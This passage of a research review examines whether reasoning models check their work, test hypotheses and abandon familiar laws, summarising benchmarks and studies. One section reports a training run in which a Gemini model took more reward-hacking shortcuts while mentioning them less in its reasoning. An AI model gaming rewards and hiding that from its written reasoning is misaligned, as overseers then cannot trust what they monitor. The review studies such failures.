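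GPT-4o recorded only whether a behaviour appeared at least once in a response. Thinking models write longer responses, so they have more chances to include one. The table is therefore good evidence that thinking models correct themselves in more of their responses, but they may not do so more often per page.

A closer comparison used two versions of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. Developers trained both from the same base model, one on examples of long reasoning and the other on ordinary answers. On maths and knowledge questions, the reasoning version corrected itself in 34.5% of responses and the other in 1.0%. Neither version had yet gone through reinforcement learning, so training on examples of long reasoning was enough to produce frequent self-correction.

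### Whether answers with checks are better

Nyandwi and colleagues then calculated each behaviour's "lift", the difference in accuracy between responses with and without it:

Lift = P(correct, given that the behaviour is present) − P(correct, given that it is absent)

For the text-only models, the lift was 12.4 percentage points for self-correction, 1.0 for hypothesis testing and −13.9 for expressing uncertainty.

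These figures are hard to interpret because a model may check more when a question is harder. In this made-up example, checking goes with better accuracy on both easy and hard questions, yet looks harmful overall:

| Questions | Answers with a check | Answers without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 19 of 20 correct (95%) | 162 of 180 correct (90%) |
| 200 hard | 54 of 120 correct (45%) | 24 of 80 correct (30%) |
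| All 400 | 73 of 140 correct (52%) | 186 of 260 correct (72%) |

Comparing answers to the same question removes this problem. Nyandwi and colleagues generated eight answers to each of 250 maths problems with Qwen3-4B. In the model's thinking version, answers with self-correction were 27 points more accurate than answers to the same problem without it. In the non-thinking version, the difference was 8 points. Answers with hypothesis testing were 5 points more accurate than those without it in the thinking version and 3 points more accurate in the non-thinking version, though the 3-point difference could be due to chance.

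Self-correction did not necessarily cause the 27-point difference. A model can only correct a mistake it can detect and fix, so self-correction may be a sign that the attempt was going well. GPT-4o also had the right answer when it labelled each response, so it may have been more likely to label a change as a correction if the final answer was right. The same problem probably affects the label for confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning, which has one of the highest lifts. Text-only responses were correct 99.6% of the time with this label and 20.0% of the time without it, a gap wide enough to suggest that GPT-4o based the label partly on whether the answer was correct.

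Self-correction seems to help mainly after something has gone wrong. Among responses in which GPT-4o found at least one failure, those with self-correction reached the right answer 39 points more often. Larger models may benefit less from it. In a test on maths questions with images, the improvement associated with self-correction fell from 30.0 points for a model with 2 billion parameters to 5.9 for one with 32 billion.

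The main study used models with only 3 to 9 billion parameters, so its figures may overstate how much self-correction helps today's leading models on similar questions. Self-correction could still matter for leading models in law discovery, because the textbook law is always wrong on NewtonBench and any model that starts from it has something to correct.

### Removing checks

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, tested the effect of checks by interrupting them. They trained a small program to detect when a model began to recheck an earlier result, and had software insert a sentence such as "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." The model usually then went on to the next step.

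The experiment used five sets of maths problems. In the first version, the program interrupted every recheck it detected. In the second, it interrupted a recheck only if similar ones had rarely found errors. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | No interruption | All detected rechecks interrupted | Only rechecks unlikely to help interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% |
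| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% |

Interrupting all detected rechecks lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The losses were small, but accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and problem set. This is much better evidence that written checks improve answers than a count of the checks would be.

The true effect of checking may be larger than measured. The program did not look for rechecks for three steps after each interruption, and some models started the same check again. Long and colleagues also did not interrupt what they call rethinking, where a model switches to another approach. Nyandwi and colleagues' self-correction label could include such changes, which may be one reason their 27-point difference is much larger. However, the inserted sentence may itself do some harm, since it instructs the model to rely on a result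 that could be wrong.

Long and colleagues had GPT-5 label the reasoning of Qwen3-8B and found that about 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. Models also reflected on their work most often on the easiest problem set the researchers examined closely, so the number of checks is a poor guide to how much checking a problem needs.

A check that confirms a result can still be a proper check. If a model compares a correct law with 20 noiseless measurements, all 20 will agree with it. But that outcome isn't known in advance, and a single mismatch would have been enough to reject the law.

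The small accuracy losses in maths may also understate how much checking helps in law discovery. A derivation already supports a maths result, but a law guessed from a few measurements has much less support until the model compares it with the other measurements. Researchers could apply Long and colleagues' method to NewtonBench by interrupting a model whenever it starts to calculate what its law predicts. If checking explains much of the reasoning models' lead, their accuracy should fall by far more than two points.

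### Altering checks

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, kept the checks but changed the numbers in them. They stopped the model after each step in a trace, made it answer immediately, and measured the probability it gave to its original answer. They did this with the step intact and with its numbers altered, then repeated both measurements with all the earlier steps altered.

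Altering the earlier steps matters because a check may seem useless when everything before it is correct. These invented probabilities show how:

| | Check intact | Check altered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.60 | 0.10 |

With the earlier steps intact, altering the check lowers the probability of the original answer by only 0.01. When the earlier steps contain errors, the intact check raises that probability by 0.50. Zhao, Sun and colleagues average the sizes of the two differences to get a "True-Thinking Score":

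Score = ½ (|0.95 − 0.94| + |0.60 − 0.10|) = 0.255

A step is called decorative if its score is close to zero. On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of all steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then, as a check, wrote out the same derivation again. Altering the numbers in the second derivation had almost no effect on the answer.

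Some of these steps may affect the answer more than their scores suggest. A model may ignore an obviously wrong number or redo the calculation without writing it down, and on an easy problem it may not need the written steps. Finding an unfamiliar law without written steps would be harder, so altering a comparison with the data could have a larger effect on that task.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues also found cases where a model's check was correct but its answer was wrong. They had altered earlier steps in the trace, and the answer followed the resulting wrong working instead of the correct check that came after it. When they changed the model's internal activity while it processed the check, it gave the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases.

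*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a more extreme result for steps that models wrote after they had settled on an answer. In 314 responses with 1,704 such steps, the answer never changed. If 1% of such responses contained a real correction, the chance of finding none in 314 would be about 4%. But the way steps were selected may partly explain the result, because a check that made a model abandon its answer might not have counted as coming after the model had settled.

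A change in the answer is also ambiguous, because an edit can confuse the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which each edit should lead to a particular new answer. For example, researchers could edit a check so that the data appear to support an exponent of 2 instead of 1.5. If the model then submits a law with an exponent of 2, it probably used the check. If it submits an unrelated law, the edit may only have disrupted its reasoning.

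### Traces from scientific tasks

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied models on tasks closer to law discovery, including identifying molecules from spectra, finding the ions in a solution and working out hidden electrical circuits. The study covers more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, but it analyzes the reasoning in only 626 of them. All 626 came from a setup in which the model alternates between writing its thoughts and using tools.

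Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the hypotheses, tests, results and interpretations in each trace, then marked the links between them. Software searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. In 68% of the traces, the model that wrote the trace obtained a result and never used it. Evidence led the model to replace a hypothesis with a new one in only 26% of the traces.

The 68% figure is the share of traces in which the model ignored at least one result, so it can be high even if models use most of their evidence. For example, a model with a 5% chance of ignoring each result would ignore at least one in 64% of runs with 20 results. The labelling rules also count everything a tool returns as evidence, including a list of files. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks that mostly required following a procedure, and was 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses.

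The 26% is also hard to judge without knowing how often the first hypothesis was wrong, because a model that starts with the right one has no reason to revise it.

Some individual traces are more damning. In one, Claude proposed a molecule and simulated its spectrum. The simulation predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. Claude wrote that its proposed molecule couldn't be right, then submitted it anyway, saying that simulations can be inaccurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much the same when it submitted the textbook heat law on NewtonBench.

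Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the structure of reasoning is similar across the models, but the rates differ a good deal:

| Pattern in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result that the model never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis that the model never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Evidence that led to a new hypothesis | 41% | 21% | 13% |
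| No revision of any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

In the text of the paper's appendix, the rate of unused results is instead 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, and the rate of evidence-driven revision is 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o. The rates in the table are probably right because they fit the headline figures of 68% and 26%, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on any single value.

We can't tell from this study whether reasoning models check more. GPT-4o is a non-reasoning model, and GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model whose long outputs Ríos-García and colleagues attribute to its reasoning. When they describe their setup, they give a temperature of 0 for Claude but no thinking setting. Thinking was probably off, because Anthropic's interface does not allow that temperature with thinking on.

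By these labels, GPT-OSS-120B, the only clear reasoning model, revised its hypotheses least. But Claude labelled each run's message history, which did not include the model's separate reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B may have done much of its checking there. It also made formatting errors in 41% of its traces, which could have disrupted its work.

Another weakness is that Claude was both subject and labeller, and it may recognise hypotheses more easily in its own phrasing than in another model's. Three experts reviewed its labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them. This supports the labels Claude assigned, but it is weaker evidence that Claude didn't overlook anything.

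In a separate experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues started new runs with steps copied from earlier ones. The software repeated the copied tool calls, so the models received real results. When models started with nearly all the steps of a failed run of the molecule or ion task, their success rate fell to 12% or less. The models evidently relied on the copied reasoning and rarely corrected it. In the ion task, though, the earlier steps may also have used up some of the limited sample, leaving less for new tests.

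### Checks missing from the trace

Researchers often can't see the whole trace because some companies hide their models' reasoning or provide only a summary. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, users complain that the summaries are a poor substitute for the full reasoning. A summary could reduce 20 lines of arithmetic to a remark that the formula fits, or leave out the check entirely. Counting checks in summaries could therefore make a model that checks every measurement look the same as one that checks two.

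Even a full reasoning trace can leave out what a model did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The concern was reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%.

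The model was probably taking more shortcuts, although someone counting words in its reasoning would have concluded that it was taking far fewer. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the text probably caused the drop in mentions.

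Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results and points out that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Training could distort the record of checking in a similar way, although the run concerned shortcuts and doesn't show that models hide or invent checks. For example, a model rewarded for short reasoning might stop writing out comparisons that it could do internally, while one rewarded for text that looks careful might write more checks without using them.

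One response is to make the model keep a better record. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, gave GPT-5.5 research questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours, and why. With an ordinary planning setup, 83% of the labelled steps in its logs were tests and 0% were explicit changes of belief. The test results presumably influenced what the model did next, but the logs don't show how.

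Their alternative makes the model record each hypothesis with a probability that it is true. The model can change this probability only by attaching evidence, and it can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. In one run, the model gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing the explanation. A researcher can trace the decision to particular results, which is rarely possible with an ordinary log.

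The model still reports the probabilities itself, and a complete record of tests does not guarantee that the tests were good. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that these hypotheses may have deserved their high starting values, or that the model may not have tested them severely enough to overturn them.

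## Are reasoning models better at testing guesses about hidden rules?

Reasoning traces often don't make clear which hypothesis a model is testing, or whether it is testing one. In rule-discovery games, the model has to state its hypothesis whenever it proposes a test, so researchers can see whether the test could have refuted it. The best reasoning model wins one such game almost twice as often as the best non-reasoning model. But when researchers switched thinking on and off in the same models, thinking helped the models find more rules even though a smaller share of their tests were ones that should fail if their hypothesis was right.

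### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known game of this kind in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. They proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each set fit, and announced the rule when they felt sure of it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 participants were right the first time, and 21 eventually found the rule, according to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026).

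A typical first hypothesis is "even numbers rising by two". Someone who believes this might try 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes". This is a positive test, because the numbers fit the hypothesis. But even numbers rising by two are always increasing, so every positive test will get a "yes" and the player will never discover the mistake that way. A negative test uses numbers that don't fit the hypothesis, such as 1, 2, 3. The answer is also "yes", which refutes the hypothesis.

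The six people who were right the first time ran an average of 1.79 negative tests for every positive one, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Psychologists called the preference for positive tests "confirmation bias" and considered it irrational. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that positive tests can refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The table applies their analysis to Wason's rule.

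| Hypothesis compared with the rule | Example | Test that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Even numbers rising by two | Only a negative test, such as 1, 2, 3 |
| Too broad | Any three different numbers | Only a positive test, such as 6, 4, 2 |
| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Either, such as 6, 4, 2 (positive) or 1, 2, 3 (negative) |
| No overlap | Decreasing numbers | Either, such as 6, 4, 2 (positive) or 1, 2, 3 (negative) |
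| Identical | Increasing numbers | None |

Negative tests matter less for the physical laws in the earlier sections. An inverse-square law predicts a particular force at every distance, so almost any accurate measurement will contradict it if the exponent is wrong. A model could therefore be bad at the 2-4-6 task and still be good at checking equations.

### A game from FalsifyBench

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) contains 100 games designed so that a player's first hypothesis will usually be too narrow. The player sees three items from a narrow category, such as vertebrates, and has to name a broader hidden category, such as animals. It has 20 turns, and on each one it either states a hypothesis and tests three new items or submits an answer. A test succeeds only if all three items belong to the hidden category.

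In the game below, GPT-5.2-Chat, an OpenAI reasoning model, started with a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and a third eye. The hidden category was body parts.

| Turn | Hypothesis or answer | Items tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialised sensory organs | Electroreceptor, Jacobson's organ, ampullae of Lorenzini | Fit |
| 2 | Structures that detect specific stimuli | Retina, cochlea, neuron | Do not fit |
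| 3 | Organs for senses beyond the usual five | Magnetoreceptor, infrared pit organ, taste bud | Fit |
| 4 | Answer: sensory organs or receptors | | Wrong |
| 5 | Sensory structures other than the main human ones | Retina, cochlea, olfactory epithelium | Fit |
| 6 | Structures involved in sensory perception | Heart, kidney, lung | Fit |
| 7 | Answer: anatomical body parts | | Correct |

The positive test on turn 1 could not have refuted the hypothesis, since all sensory organs are body parts. The negative test on turn 2 included a neuron, but the items failed as the hypothesis predicted, so the model learned little. The decisive test came on turn 6, when hearts, kidneys and lungs fit even though they are not sensory organs, which meant the category had to be broader. The model already knew from its wrong answer on turn 4 that something was wrong, so negative tests alone don't explain the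 correction.

### Which models won

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested 12 models, with the reasoning models at medium effort. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. The best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%, and the other non-reasoning models won 33% to 35%. The smallest reasoning models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-Nano, won 21% and 12%, less than any non-reasoning model.

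The non-reasoning models also used more positive tests, which made up 66% to 82% of their tests, compared with 39% for GPT-5-Mini, 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 24% for GPT-OSS-20B. Across the 12 models, those with a smaller share of positive tests tended to win a larger share of games (rank correlation −0.779).

Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 1,200 games:

log-odds of winning = 1.955 − 4.148·c − 0.123·o + u

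Here c is the share of positive tests in the game, o is 1 if a human found an error in the feedback and 0 otherwise, and u is an adjustment for each model. For an average model in a game with no detected feedback errors, the formula gives a 71% chance of winning if a quarter of the tests are positive and a 24% chance if three quarters are.

Swapping positive tests for negative ones would not necessarily raise a model's chances of winning by 47 points, because the regression doesn't account for some categories being harder than others. Most models won no more than 30% of games where the category was artifacts (man-made objects), and those games also had the highest share of positive tests. A hard category could cause both the positive tests and the losses, just as hard questions can make checking look harmful.

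Models that ran more negative tests did not always win more games. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its hypothesis with 59% of its tests, the highest rate of any model, but GPT-5.2-Chat, whose rate was 50%, won the most games.

GPT-5.2-Chat also lost a game in which it ran good tests but failed to compare its answer with the results. The hidden category was artifacts, and nine of the model's 14 tests were labelled negative. By turn 11, it had come close with "man-made components of engineered systems". It then tried rules about syllables and letters, and on turn 19 it submitted "countable nouns". But it had already learned that two sets of countable nouns did not fit: "cat, dog, bird" and "rock, tree, river".

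In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, at least one of its hypotheses was about the words' form, such as their spelling, rather than their meaning.

### Each model judged its own game

In FalsifyBench, a separate copy of the same model judged whether the items fit the hidden rule and whether the answer was correct, so a weak model could lose because it got bad feedback. In human checks, most models' judgements were 85% to 95% accurate. GPT-5-Nano and GLM-5 were about equally reliable as judges, but GPT-5-Nano won 12% of its games and GLM-5 won 58%, so bad feedback can't explain all the differences between models.

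The regression showed almost no effect of errors in the feedback, but it could easily have missed a real effect because the human checked only one test and one answer per game. If a judge is right 90% of the time and makes ten judgements, there is a 65% chance of at least one error, and checking only one or two of the judgements will usually miss it.

Each model also labelled its own tests as positive or negative, which is a more serious problem for measuring how well it checks hypotheses. In the lost game, GPT-5.2-Chat guessed that the words contain the letter "o" and tested chair, car and computer. The test counts as negative because two of these words have no "o". But on the next turn the model wrote that all three contain the letter, so this was probably a spelling mistake rather than an attempt to refute the hypothesis.

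FalsifyBench didn't test any model both with and without reasoning, and none of its reasoning models is known to share a base model with a non-reasoning one. DeepSeek-V3.1 has both modes but appears only in the non-reasoning group.

### The same models with thinking on and off

Jhaveri and colleagues made this comparison using a version of the 2-4-6 task. They used 16 hidden rules, such as "all odd" or "c is the smallest", with five starting sets for each, for a total of 80 games. The model alternated between stating a rule and testing three numbers for 45 rounds. A program gave the feedback, so it was always accurate.

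In each of the first three pairs, one Qwen3 model played with thinking off and on. The fourth pair is Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's outputs. The table separates the rules a model found after testing from those it got right before its first test. These figures, and the shares of negative tests, are calculated from the published results.

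| Model | Rules found, without and with thinking | Found after testing | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6%, 21% | 5%, 13% | 26%, 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23%, 34% | 5%, 21% | 42%, 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33%, 41% | 10%, 26% | 33%, 12% |
| Llama 70B and its reasoning version | 21%, 35% | 16%, 28% | 27%, 24% |

Thinking raised success in all four pairs, by an average of 12 points. The improvement was larger for rules found after testing, where the three Qwen models more than doubled their success. But the share of negative tests fell in every pair, and Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that reduced confirmation bias does not explain the gains.

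Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the software counted a test as negative whenever the numbers didn't fit the model's stated rule, even if the mismatch was accidental. A model with thinking off wrote only about 7 to 14 tokens per turn and may often have made such mistakes. Still, these results don't suggest that thinking made models more likely to try to refute their hypotheses.

Thinking probably helped the models make better use of the results. A thinking model wrote about 1,000 tokens per turn, enough to compare a rule with every earlier answer before stating it. With thinking off, the model had to reply in a single line, as Claude may have had to in PhysGym. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, also had to reply in a single line. It named the right rule before any test in nine games and never found the rule in the other 71, despite 45 rounds of tests in each.

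Thinking helped less consistently in a second game, the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study how children learn about causes. The player puts objects on a machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to work out which objects matter and how they combine. Over 192 games, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 11% to 32% and Qwen3-14B's from 25% to 50%. Qwen3-32B's rate dropped from 64% to 57%, which could be chance. But the Llama model won 78% of games and its reasoning version won only 41%, a gap too large to be chance. The reasoning version also ran a smaller share of negative tests.

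### Making models run more negative tests

Experiments that changed how often models ran negative tests give better evidence that these tests help. Jhaveri and colleagues told the models to pick a feature of the last example, test numbers with the opposite feature, and try to contradict their current idea as well as confirm it. In the number game, these instructions raised the thinking models' success rate by an average of 12 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 61%, and its share of negative tests rose from 12% to 35%. Without thinking, the average gain was only six points, and the share of negative tests did not clearly change.

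The instruction could have helped in other ways, for example by suggesting which features to consider. A training experiment reduces this worry. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the tests it had proposed under the instruction, along with its reasoning about them, but not on its stated rules. They then removed the instruction and gave the model new rules to find. It found 64% of them, up from 41% before the training. In the Blicket test, which it had not trained on, it improved from 57% to 77%.

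So better tests lead to more discoveries, and a thinking model can learn to run them, but thinking alone did not produce them. In FalsifyBench, the best reasoning models ran many more negative tests than the non-reasoning models, but this may be due to differences in size or in training other than reasoning. In Jhaveri and colleagues' number game, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most rules (73%). About 40% of its tests were negative, a larger share than for any other thinking model without special instructions.

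### Finding rules in fixed examples

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning models at inferring rules from a fixed record. They invented variants of chess, Texas Hold'em, a dice game and blackjack, each with ordinary and special rules. A model had to state the rules after reading a game's transcript, without being able to try moves of its own.

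Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right, but the reasoning models did worse than the non-reasoning models on the special rules in all four games. For example, one special chess piece moves any number of squares in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. Non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 identified this rule in 55% to 65% of cases, while their reasoning counterparts identified it in fewer than 25%.

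The reasoning and non-reasoning models were poorly matched in size. The non-reasoning models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2, were all large. Two of the four reasoning models, QwQ-32B and "DeepSeek-R1", had 32 billion parameters. This R1 was smaller than the full-size model tested in NewtonBench, and was presumably a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. A third, Grok-3-Mini, was the small version of Grok-3. Only OpenAI's o3 was a leading reasoning model at the time, and size is unlikely to explain its poor results.

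GPT-4o also judged whether each model's rule matched the true one, voting three times and taking the majority. Its judgments may have been biased toward answers phrased the way it would phrase them, including its own.

The transcripts contain little information about each rule. Each of the eight types of chess piece might appear only three times, and several rules can fit three moves. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a piece moves from c3 to f4. The true rule is a straight line followed by one diagonal square, so the piece could have gone through e3. The model answered that the piece moves in a straight line and then one square vertically. That rule also fits the move, through f3, and it would fit any other move by the same piece that starts sideways, so checking the answer against such moves would not have revealed the error.

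Jin and colleagues classified this case as correct reasoning followed by a badly worded answer. But in the reasoning they printed, the piece moves from f3 to g4, which is the wrong square, so their labels warrant some caution.

### A theory of harmful steps

To explain their results, Jin and colleagues treat reasoning as a series of small corrections to a belief. Each step poses a question, gets a noisy answer and moves the belief accordingly. If every step is equally good, the expected squared error after N steps is:

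E(N) = (1 − γα)² · E(N − 1) + γ²σ²

Here α measures how well the question is aimed, where 1 means straight at the truth and a negative value means away from it. The step size γ is how far the model moves its belief, and σ² is the noise in the answers. The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds new noise. Jin and colleagues conclude that error must fall and then rise, so reasoning has an ideal length, beyond which further steps increase the error.

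The formula does not lead to that conclusion, because when α, γ and σ² are constant, the error can never fall and then rise. Suppose the error starts at 100, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.4 and σ² = 25. It falls to 68, 47.5 and 34.4 over the first three steps, then levels off at about 11.1. If it starts below 11.1, it rises towards that value. In their proof, Jin and colleagues treat noise from earlier steps as permanent, but a well-aimed step reduces old noise along with the rest of the error.

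The error can rise if later steps are worse than earlier ones. In the same example, it falls to 20.7 after five steps, but rises to 29.0 if the sixth question points the wrong way (α = −0.25). That could well happen when a model runs out of good ideas and starts trying strange ones, as GPT-5.2-Chat did with syllables and letters. But this is an assumption about how models reason, which the theory cannot prove.

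The theory also has no step for rejecting a hypothesis outright, which is the kind of checking that matters here. It represents a belief as a point that moves gradually towards the truth, but a hypothesis about a chess piece is more often kept or dropped, and a single contradictory move can be enough to reject it.

Jin and colleagues attribute at least 80% of the failures they analysed to mistakes within a step, so their labels don't show that long reasoning was the main problem either. The most common mistake was unnecessary arithmetic, such as calculating that one move covered a distance of 7.28 and concluding that the piece could go anywhere within about 8. Only 1% to 8% of failures fell into the category meant to cover stopping too early or too late, and the example they print for it is the badly worded answer above.

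The reasoning models improved when Jin and colleagues gave them worked examples, a limit of 1,000 tokens, and a procedure that included proposing a rule and verifying it. In chess and dice, accuracy on three of the special rules rose by 20% to 40%. With this help, the reasoning models beat the unaided non-reasoning models in most of the games. So they could find many of these rules, but not by reasoning in their usual way. The NeurIPS version of the paper, *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has a milder subtitle, in which reasoning only "sometimes" hurts more than it helps.

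### What could reconcile the results

The models in FalsifyBench and in Jin and colleagues' study differ in size and age. FalsifyBench used newer models, and its smallest reasoning models also did worse than larger non-reasoning ones. But neither difference fully explains the conflicting results, because QwQ-32B and GPT-4o were tested in both Jin and colleagues' games and the number game. On the special rules in the games' fixed transcripts, the reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, did worse than GPT-4o and the other non-reasoning models. In the number game, QwQ-32B found 50% of the rules and GPT-4o found 11%. The reply format doesn't explain the reversal either, since both prompts called for little more than the rule.

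The ability to run new tests is a more promising explanation. Jin and colleagues describe their transcripts as examples of legal play. Suppose a model concludes that a piece can move anywhere within a distance of 8, which is too broad. Only a forbidden move that its rule allows can refute the rule, and a record of legal moves contains none, so the model can check the whole transcript and still keep its rule. In the number game, a model can test a case that its rule wrongly allows and learn that the rule is wrong. Thinking at length about a few legal moves may just produce more elaborate rules that fit them.

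*The Curse of CoT* (2025) also found limits to step-by-step reasoning in tasks where models learn from examples in the prompt. It tested 16 models on nine benchmarks, and models trained for long reasoning did not fully overcome these limits. But the Llama model's reasoning version did much worse on the Blicket test even though it could choose its own tests, so being able to choose tests does not guarantee that reasoning models will do better.

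Nobody seems to have repeated Jin and colleagues' games with newer models. The closest recent evidence comes from *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026), a study from the AI company Hugging Face in which models run their own tests in the card game Eleusis. The player tries one card at a time, learns whether a secret rule allows it, and has up to 30 turns to find the rule. GPT-5.2 Pro found the rule in 97% of rounds, and GPT-5.2 at high effort found it in 95%.

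All of Louapre's models reason, so the results can't show what reasoning adds. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, played at two levels of effort. It scored about 13 points per round at low effort and 14.0 at high effort, where it soon used more than ten times as many tokens per turn. The score also rewards good timing and penalises wrong guesses, so the difference in finding rules might be larger or smaller than the difference in scores.

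Louapre found that when models reported 80% confidence in a rule, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Some of their rules fit every card so far but failed on new cards because they were more complicated than necessary. Louapre did not measure how often models chose cards to try to refute their hypotheses.

Others did not fit even the cards already played. In one round, the rule was that ranks come in pairs, and the accepted cards were two sixes, two nines, two sevens and another nine. Claude Haiku 4.5, with thinking on, proposed a long rule about suits and positions that included the pairs but also limited each rank to two appearances, although three nines had already been accepted.

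## Do reasoning models give up a familiar law when the data contradict it?

Suppose a model receives measurements of an orbit and answers that gravity weakens with the square of distance. It may have worked this out from the measurements, or it may have ignored them and remembered Newton's law. The answer fits the measurements either way, so a good fit doesn't show which happened. But if the measurements come from an orbit where gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3, a model that answers from memory will be wrong.

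PhysGym found that Claude's laws fit its own experiments worst when it had the fullest description, which hints that models may keep a familiar law when the data contradict it. Other researchers have tested this directly by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes too. Models that can reason often keep the familiar answer. Very few of these tests compare reasoning with non-reasoning models, so we learn more from them about how reasoning models fail than about what reasoning adds.

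### How much evidence should it take?

A familiar law deserves a head start because it is usually right. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, uses Bayes' rule to describe how evidence can overcome it. For data D, a familiar law F and an altered law A:

log [P(A | D) / P(F | D)] = log [P(D | A) / P(D | F)] + log [P(A) / P(F)]

The more strongly a model initially favors the familiar law, the more contrary data it should need before giving it up. Suppose it initially treats the familiar law as 1,000 times more likely than the altered one, and each measurement is ten times more likely under the altered law. After three measurements the two laws are equally likely, and after four the altered law is ten times more likely. The model can therefore reasonably keep the familiar law after two measurements, but not after 20.

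Whether a model gives up what it learned in training also depends on how the contradicting evidence is presented. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier studies in which a text contradicted what a model had learned. Models kept their learned answer 47% of the time in a study where researchers had only swapped a name in a passage, but followed the text 96% of the time in a study where the contradicting text was fluent. The rate at which models keep their learned answers is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the evidence.

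### Altered gravity, springs and drag

Chauhan pairs familiar physical laws with slightly altered versions. An agent built on Claude receives a table of observations with neutral variable names, analyses it in Python and reports a law. It can't run experiments. Software then tests separately whether the law predicts new motions within a set error and whether it has the right form.

| System | Familiar law | Altered law | Runs that found the altered law | Runs that predicted well |
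|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Force falls with distance² | Force falls with distance^2.3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Drag | Drag grows with speed | Drag grows with speed^1.6 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Spring | Force grows with stretch | Force grows with stretch^1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Pull grows with sin θ | Pull grows with sin θ · (1 + 0.4\|θ\|) | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The agent found the altered law in 5 of 20 runs and predicted well in 8. These totals include three runs on two other systems, whose design Chauhan is still checking. Two of the failures were answers that the software couldn't read.

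The agent can abandon a famous law. In one gravity run, it noticed that the orbit's closest point kept moving, used this to reject the inverse-square law, and estimated an exponent of 2.30. The movement is hard to miss, because the closest point stays put under an inverse-square force, while an exponent of 2.3 moves it by about 70 degrees per turn if the orbit is nearly circular. Most of the gravity runs that found the law still predicted badly, perhaps because small errors in the constants build up over several orbits.

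In a drag run, by contrast, the agent made the right comparison by fitting the exponent freely. It got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but discarded this result and submitted the familiar linear law because it was simpler. The linear law still passed the prediction test.

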